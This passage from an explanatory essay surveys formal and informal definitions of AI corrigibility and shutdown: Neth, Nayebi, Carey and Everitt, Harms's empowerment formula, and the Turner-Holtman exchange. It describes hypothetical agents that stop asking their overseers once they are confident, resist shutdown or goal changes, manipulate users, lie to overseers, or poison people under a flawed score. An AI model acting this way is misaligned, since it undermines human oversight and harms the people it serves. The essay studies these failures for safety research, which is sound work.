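In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves nine times in ten, and an approved booking is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

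If Rob mishears "yes" as "no" or the reverse with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, because mistaken refusals lose 40.5e and mistaken approvals lose another 0.5e. Once Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of answers, booking without asking is better. A more confident agent will start ignoring its overseer at a lower error rate.

Neth's other argument is that an agent may not value learning. A theorem shows that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated agent would know this about itself. If an agent assigns any probability to updating wrongly, there are some situations in which it does best to turn down free information.

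Designers might also build an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.2 and −2 with probability 0.8, and the human answers wrongly one time in ten. Asking leads to +4 with probability 0.18 and to −2 with probability 0.08, for an average value of 0.56, so an expected utility maximiser asks. A risk-averse agent might start from the worst outcome and multiply each possible improvement by the square of the chance of getting it. For this agent, asking is worth −2 + 0.92² × 2 + 0.18² × 4 ≈ −0.18. Switching itself off is worth 0, so its caution leads it to do that instead of anything useful.

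These objections don't apply to Nayebi's agent, which waits because waiting scores +1, not because it expects to learn something. Its obedience therefore survives wrong beliefs or a noisy channel, either of which would eliminate obedience that depends on the agent's beliefs. This is the best argument for treating obedience as a safety property in its own right, but an agent with built-in obedience leaves every mistake by the overseer uncorrected.

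### Overseers who have to approve everything

An agent built to obey can do more harm when its overseers are less attentive. The proofs assume that overseers pay attention, and the designs require them to do so often. In Nayebi's multi-round version, any action without approval counts as a failure, so the agent has to ask for approval each time. If an agent made 1,000 proposals a day and its overseer spent thirty seconds on each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours.

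Usually, most of those proposals are harmless. If one in a thousand is harmful, an overseer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, and their daily record looks almost identical to a vigilant overseer's. But the agent is then in effect unsupervised, and the human is like the overseer in Proposition 2 who always answers ON.

Requiring approval only for risky actions would make it easier for human reviewers to stay attentive, but someone must decide which actions are risky. In Nayebi's multi-round model, designers make a similar judgement when they assign each action a number for how much it erodes human control. This works for actions the designers foresaw. Letting the agent classify actions would bring back the problem of it relying on its own estimates to decide when to ask.

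The number of proposals an overseer approves is weak evidence of oversight. A better check would be to mix harmful test proposals in with the real ones and count how many the overseer rejects. An overseer who rejects 95 out of 100 still isn't vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, which allows no lapses, but designers would know roughly how far the real situation is from the one the theorem assumes.

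### Overseers who want to do harm

An overseer's attention does not prevent harm that the overseer intends. Carey and Everitt say that users may make unreasonable or harmful requests, and that designers must then add constraints that reduce the user's control. They would prefer a system that answers to a democratic process, though they note that such a process can also produce inappropriate requests. They also see control as useful because it makes it easier to hold designers and users accountable for what a system does.

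The formal definition of shutdown instructability can accept an agent that helps a criminal, depending on whose interests it counts. Suppose a user wants help emptying a neighbour's bank account. The theft is worth +5 to the user and −50 to the neighbour, and stopping is worth 0 to both. If the utility function U measures only the user's interests, the agent can help with the theft and still be shutdown instructable. It would stop on request, the user has no reason to stop it, and stopping does no harm. The agent also counts as beneficial, because U includes the user's gain but not the neighbour's loss.

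If U includes the neighbour, the theft is worth −45. A vigilant overseer would stop it and the thief doesn't, so an agent that helps fails the vigilance condition. An agent that refuses passes, because the thief then has nothing to stop. Whether the three conditions permit the agent to help or require it to refuse therefore depends on whose interests U includes. Designers who want the agent to refuse have to decide whose interests count and by how much, which is one of the decisions supporters of obedience hoped to avoid.

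An attacker might also change the agent itself. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that violates corrigibility only if some other program eventually finishes running. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible. Operators who suspect tampering can still check the agent over a limited number of steps, but a clean result covers only those steps.

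### Separating "stop" from "do this"

Much of the conflict between obedience and refusal comes from treating all instructions alike. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition covers only requests to shut down. An agent can refuse to write a phishing email, refuse again when the user insists, and still meet the condition if it shuts down when told to. The user goes without the agent's help, but the refusal can't become a struggle for control because the agent accepts shutdown. If the agent was wrong to refuse, people can switch it off and correct it.

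Nayebi's agent has fewer ways to refuse in the one-round version, because the action is fixed and the agent's only alternatives to deferring are to act without approval or switch itself off. In the version with many rounds, the agent chooses what to propose, and the possible actions may include doing nothing. If so, it could decline a harmful job by proposing to do nothing and still get the full score for deference. An agent that proposed to do nothing in every round would also get that score, so only the task objective prevents it from being idle.

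The separation requires "stop" to mean a complete shutdown. "Stop the cooling pump and keep the furnace running" uses the word, but it is an instruction for operating a furnace. If an agent had to obey every order phrased as a stop, a malicious user could choose which of its activities continued. The agent should be free to refuse the order about the pump, but it should still comply if someone shuts down the whole plant.

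Even a complete shutdown can do harm, as in Carey and Everitt's example of a system that runs an electricity network. An obedient agent has to stop even if the overseer is mistaken or malicious. The caution condition gives limited protection because it only requires shutdown to be harmless on average. A surgical robot may meet this condition if it is safe to stop at almost every moment of an operation, but an attacker can wait for the one moment when stopping would injure the patient.

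An attacker can also cause harm by shutting an agent down, as when a burglar turns off a security system. Refusing harmful orders doesn't help here, because the harm comes from the system being off. If the agent is allowed to ignore shutdown requests that it believes are malicious, it might also ignore a legitimate overseer whose reasons it doesn't understand, as the vehicle did with the child in the road.

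Designers can reduce this risk by making shutdown safer and restricting who can order it. A surgical robot could stop in a position that lets a surgeon take over, and a second system could take over the security agent's work. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should hand control to its owner when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. An identity check would stop the child, but it would also delay a bystander who has seen a danger that the owner hasn't. Anyone within reach can press the emergency stop on a lathe, which is sensible because a stopped lathe does no harm, but fewer people should be able to stop a hospital ventilator because stopping it can harm the patient.

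## The view that corrigibility is a disposition current formulas miss

Each definition so far has needed another condition to exclude some bad agent that met the earlier ones. Some researchers expect this to continue indefinitely. They say degenerate agents keep appearing because the formulas describe outward behaviour or a single incentive, while corrigibility is one disposition that produces all the right behaviour together.

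Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that corrigibility is a disposition current formulas miss in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (CAST), a series of essays from 2024. He compares the usual approach to corrigibility to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. The result is dead every time, but no one can conclude from this whether a whole animal could live.

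### An agent that treats itself as a flawed tool

Harms's informal definition describes an agent that cautiously regards itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal (his word for the overseer) to fix its flaws and mistakes. A later version adds that the overseer must be able to fix them *freely*, which excludes an agent that secretly controls the overseer's choices.

Corrigibility in this sense is meant to be the agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes it as the overriding objective for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Most other proposals combine corrigibility with a task, and Harms expects the task to override corrigibility, because almost any task gives an agent reasons to gain power and avoid interference. He also thinks that corrigibility is simpler than human values and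 that a near miss is easier to survive, because an almost corrigible agent may still let people repair it, while an agent with almost the right values may not.

Harms uses a story to argue that an agent with no task of its own need not be idle. In the story, an overseer tells an agent called Cora to draw cats. Cora doesn't care about cats, and the drawings don't affect whether the overseer can correct it. Cora draws them anyway, because giving orders is one of the ways he corrects it, and ignoring even one order would weaken his control.

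In other stories, the same goal leads Cora to do things that formal definitions have to require separately. Cora keeps a searchable record of its thoughts in case they contain a fault, whereas Hudson's transformed agent had no reason to report its own faults. When told to shut down while painting a car, Cora asks whether to put the paint away first.

In the hardest story, an overseer gets drunk on Fridays, which leaves him less able to correct the agent, Cora. Secretly giving him a drug that removed his desire for alcohol would increase his power over Cora. Cora instead offers him the drug openly and accepts his refusal, partly because acting on his behalf might shift power from him to Cora.

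Harms says the stories illustrate the behaviour he wants rather than how to get it. They also leave some doubt about whether one goal is enough. Taken alone, "empower the overseer" seems to favour the secret drug, and Cora refuses only because it is also cautious and averse to manipulation. Harms considers these aspects of the same concept, but in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions* (Harms, 2024) he lists whether empowerment captures corrigibility among the things he is still confused about.

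### Measuring the overseer's power

Harms also tried to turn the idea into a formula. It starts from the overseer's power, which he understands as the degree to which their values shape the world *through their actions*:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the overseer's environment, including the AI, and v is a set of values that assigns a number to each outcome. The two terms work as follows:

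- **First term.** The overseer acts as someone with values v would. The world then responds to that action as if the overseer's values were some other set, v′. The result is d, and v(d) is how good it is by the original values.
- **Second term.** The overseer acts on v′, and the world responds to that action and to v′. The result is d′, again judged by v. This is the baseline for having no power.

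Both sets of values come from a fixed distribution, Q, which gives simpler values more weight. Harms didn't use the values people are actually likely to have, because an agent could then raise its score by making people's values more random.

The mismatch in the first term distinguishes what the overseer does from what the agent knows the overseer wants. In Harms's example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. By symmetry, the baseline is the average value of the three foods, about 13.3.

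| Servants | First term | Queen's power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each other food 15% | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 |
| Read her body language and always bring her favourite | 13.3 | 0 |

The last servants give her exactly what she wants, but she has no power because her orders make no difference.

Harms then scores a policy π against the null policy π₀, under which the agent does nothing:

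empowerment(π) = E[power under π] − E[power under π₀]

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

The last factor compares the values the overseer will probably have under the agent's policy with the values they would probably have if the agent did nothing. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Harms multiplies the two quantities because he sees no principled way to say how many units of empowerment a change in someone's values is worth.

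The formula was meant to exclude several degenerate agents. An idle agent scores 0 because it adds nothing to the overseer's power. An agent that forces everyone to order pizza leaves them with no power, since their orders no longer depend on what they value. The similarity factor penalises brainwashing. If brainwashing raised empowerment from 30 to 50 but lowered similarity from 1 to 0.4, the score would fall from 30 to 20.

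However, it doesn't exclude Carey and Everitt's chatbot that manipulates its user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite. Suppose Q gives equal weight to wanting a conversation and not wanting one. With their payoffs of +1, −1 and 0, the user's power is 1/2 with both this chatbot and the respectful one, because the user's request still determines what happens, only in reverse. Manipulation that changes what people say without changing what they value doesn't affect the similarity factor.

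### What happens in the toy problems

Before he had the formula, Harms sketched a points system for the shutdown problem. The agent gets 50 points if the overseer can give commands that reflect their preferences, 100 for following the commands, and −200 for manipulating the overseer. If the overseer has asked for paperclips, an agent that makes them honestly gets 150. One that does nothing gets at most 50, and a manipulator gets at most −50. But nearly every action has a tiny chance of changing a person's values, and if that counts as manipulation, almost anything the agent does will lose it 200 points.

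Harms then applied the formula to a game in which the agent acts, the overseer acts, and the agent responds. He argues that the agent will first protect the overseer's values and help the overseer express them. It won't shut down before the overseer asks, even if it knows they almost certainly want it off, because it couldn't respond to any other order once it was off. When they do ask, it shuts down. The formula therefore seems to exclude shutdown-seekers too, though Harms reasons informally and doesn't prove the result.

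The game leaves out the useful work that an agent is supposed to do before anyone stops it. Including that work requires several rounds, and the formula then gives bad results. If the agent averages its score over all rounds, it can keep following an early order to make paperclips forever, whatever the overseer says later. It may also refuse to shut down, because shutting down would deprive future overseers of a powerful servant. Evidence that they won't want one makes no difference, since the formula draws their values from Q. Harms suggests giving most of the weight to the present moment but doesn't work out the details.

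He concedes other failures. The similarity factor discourages the agent from discussing the history of philosophy, because the discussion might change the overseer's mind. It also stops the agent from protecting an overseer from someone else's manipulation, because the overseer's values would have changed if the agent had done nothing. The formula doesn't require the agent to warn people about outcomes they haven't foreseen, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent with a faulty picture of the world will behave safely.

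### An agent that scores best by ruining everything

In 2025, Harms reported a much worse flaw. The formula subtracts its second term, so an agent can raise its score by making that term very low.

In a small example, half of the possible overseers prefer tea and half prefer coffee. Each overseer values their favourite drink at 1, the other at 0 and poison at −10. An overseer's orders always reveal their values, and the agent also knows what the overseer really wants.

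| Agent | First term | Second term | Power | What a real overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what they order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | their favourite |
| Ignores orders, serves what they want | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | their favourite |
| Serves poison if the order matches what they want, and the order if it doesn't | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 | poison |

When v and v′ are the same, the poison appears in both terms and cancels out. When they differ, the poisoner serves the order in the first term and poison in the second, for a difference of 1 − (−10) = 11. They differ half the time, so the poisoner's score is 5.5. But this agent poisons people when they order what they want, which real people usually do.

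Dropping the second term fixes the example, since the three agents then score 1, 0.5 and −4.5. But Harms warns that when an order is ambiguous, an agent using the repaired formula will favour outcomes that suit the most typical values. Having an AI that gathers power on one's behalf might suit most values, so the agent could start gathering power before the overseer has made their wishes clear. He recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

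Harms had warned from the beginning that the formula was certainly wrong and that nobody should train an AI on it. Still, its failure weakens his explanation of why degenerate agents keep appearing. He had the whole disposition in mind when he wrote the formula, yet it allowed an agent far worse than an idle one. Working through the algebra also exposed a mistake that his readers had apparently missed for more than a year. An equally serious mistake in the informal definition would be harder to find, because nobody can calculate what that definition implies.

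### A compact core

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, also suspects that corrigibility has a simple central principle. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that "reasons as if it were incomplete and deferring to an outside force". Its builders think they may have made design errors, and the agent reasons about correcting them as the builders would. The principle doesn't mention human values, so it might be the same for aliens building an AI. An agent that reasoned this way would need no separate rules about buttons, deception and successors.

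The main objection is that an idea people find simple may be very hard to build into a machine. The difference between a map and the territory is easy to grasp, but that doesn't tell an engineer how to make an AI respect it or how to check that the AI's plans respect it. The principle must also overcome the stamp collector's reason for resisting a change of goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares such a change to a pill that would make people want to murder. People would refuse the pill even though they would enjoy murder after taking it.

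Harms proposes giving the agent the single goal of empowering its overseer, so that it has no other goals to protect. The agent might still resist losing that goal, as a shutdown-seeking agent might, unless empowering the overseer includes letting them remove the goal.

In a more optimistic 2017 essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that corrigible agents would help keep themselves corrigible. An agent that wants its overseers to stay in control has a reason to tell them about its faults and help fix them. Designers then don't need to get corrigibility exactly right, because any agent that starts out corrigible enough will tend to become more corrigible.

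Harms relied on this picture in 2024 but now thinks it leaves out a serious difficulty. Two agents can behave almost equally corrigibly yet work very differently. Suppose some neural networks come close to perfect corrigibility but none can reach it. Judged by behaviour, the best of them is almost at the bottom of the basin, but improving on it requires an entirely different kind of machine. The agent may sincerely help its designers build that machine, but such a large change could lose the corrigibility they already had. Christiano's claim therefore gives more reason for hope about small repairs than about redesigns.

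### A narrower definition

*Simplifying Corrigibility* takes the opposite approach to Harms. It argues that even the 2015 definition is too broad and limits the word to an agent's lack of resistance to having its goals modified, because a ranking of final outcomes can't easily express this property. Designers can write other desirable properties into the agent's utility function, so corrigibility doesn't need to include them.

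Harms replied that the post had left out the 2015 ban on manipulation and asked where that ban belonged. An agent that accepts every modification but steers people towards the ones it prefers would satisfy the narrow definition. Its designers could ban manipulation separately, but they would still need a definition of manipulation, which is missing. The narrow approach makes one property easier to state and prove but leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

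### Turner's objection to Holtman

The dispute over names and formal properties became explicit in a 2021 exchange about Koen Holtman's safety layer. Alexander Turner, who had proposed non-obstruction the year before, objected to how Holtman's 2019 paper used the word "corrigible". Turner thought Holtman had claimed corrigibility after showing only that an agent satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. In his own work on power-seeking, Turner wrote "POWER" in capitals for his formal quantity so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the ordinary idea.

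Turner uses "corrigibility" to mean a way of thinking in which an agent recognises that its motives may be flawed beyond its own ability to fix and defers to people for that reason. He also doubted that designers could make an advanced agent's model of the world pick out the right event. For example, if the off switch is a signal that reads 0 or 1, it is unclear how the agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

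Holtman said that Turner's description of the paper was broadly right and asked why anyone had expected something else. The paper listed six properties, five of them from 2015, and used "corrigible" as shorthand for having all six, which is normal practice in mathematics. It also stated the conditions under which its proofs held. Holtman didn't claim zero risk, and he agreed that the layer only makes it much more likely that an agent won't resist.

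He wanted the rock to stop the agent. He didn't trust any learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency, so he accepted an occasional accidental shutdown. This is a good answer for a machine that is safe to stop, but it doesn't help if the agent's model doesn't represent the signal correctly.

Turner had read about six pages and said he was judging the abstract more than the whole paper. His complaint holds for the abstract, which described a layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". That sounds like a claim about machines people might run. A proof about a model supports such a claim only if the machine matches the model, which needs separate evidence. Holtman said he wouldn't know how to begin formalising the humility Turner and Yudkowsky had in mind. He has since tried to avoid the word "corrigibility" in his technical papers.

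### Behaviour or intention

Carey and Everitt's testable, behavioural definition and the 2015 ban on *attempts* to manipulate or deceive disagree about some agents:

- An agent honestly but wrongly assures its overseer that a harmful plan is safe, and the overseer lets it continue. It attempts no deceit, but it fails the vigilance condition in shutdown instructability.
- Another agent lies to its overseer, who sees through the lie and stops it in time. The result may satisfy every behavioural condition, although the agent is looking for ways to mislead people and may find a better one.

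A behavioural definition treats the second agent as acceptable until it succeeds. Testing also can't fully confirm that an agent meets the formal conditions, because they cover everything the agent would do and testers see only a sample. An agent that disobeys 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 of a set of independent tests (0.997^1000). Knowing that an agent had the right intentions would give people a reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations, but they would need a theory of what counts as an intention and a way to detect one inside the machine.

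Another problem with an informal concept is that nobody can prove an agent fits it. People who agree on its wording may also disagree about which cases it covers. One sympathetic reader summarised Harms's proposal as an agent that wants whatever its overseer wants. Harms rejected this summary with an example. He wants to become someone who likes exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An agent that served his wants might rearrange it anyway, while a corrigible one would follow his instructions, even if his mistrust was unjustified.

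Harms would teach the concept through carefully chosen examples because he trusts people's ability to spot subtle failures in concrete cases more than he trusts an equation. A critic objected that the examples might reflect several incompatible ideas of manipulation, so luck would determine which one the AI learned. Harms proposed starting with a few familiar tasks, identifying every form of manipulation that could arise in them, and training the agent to be passive everywhere else. Designers would then gradually extend the range of permitted tasks, and the agent's usefulness would depend on how far they were willing to extend it.

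Harms has since become more pessimistic about knowing when to extend it. A mechanic who stops an engine's grinding noise may not have fixed the fault. Engineers normally find out by running the engine, but running a powerful AI to see whether it is truly corrigible could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Harms now thinks that designers would need a good theory of how minds work to know what else to check, and that they don't have one.
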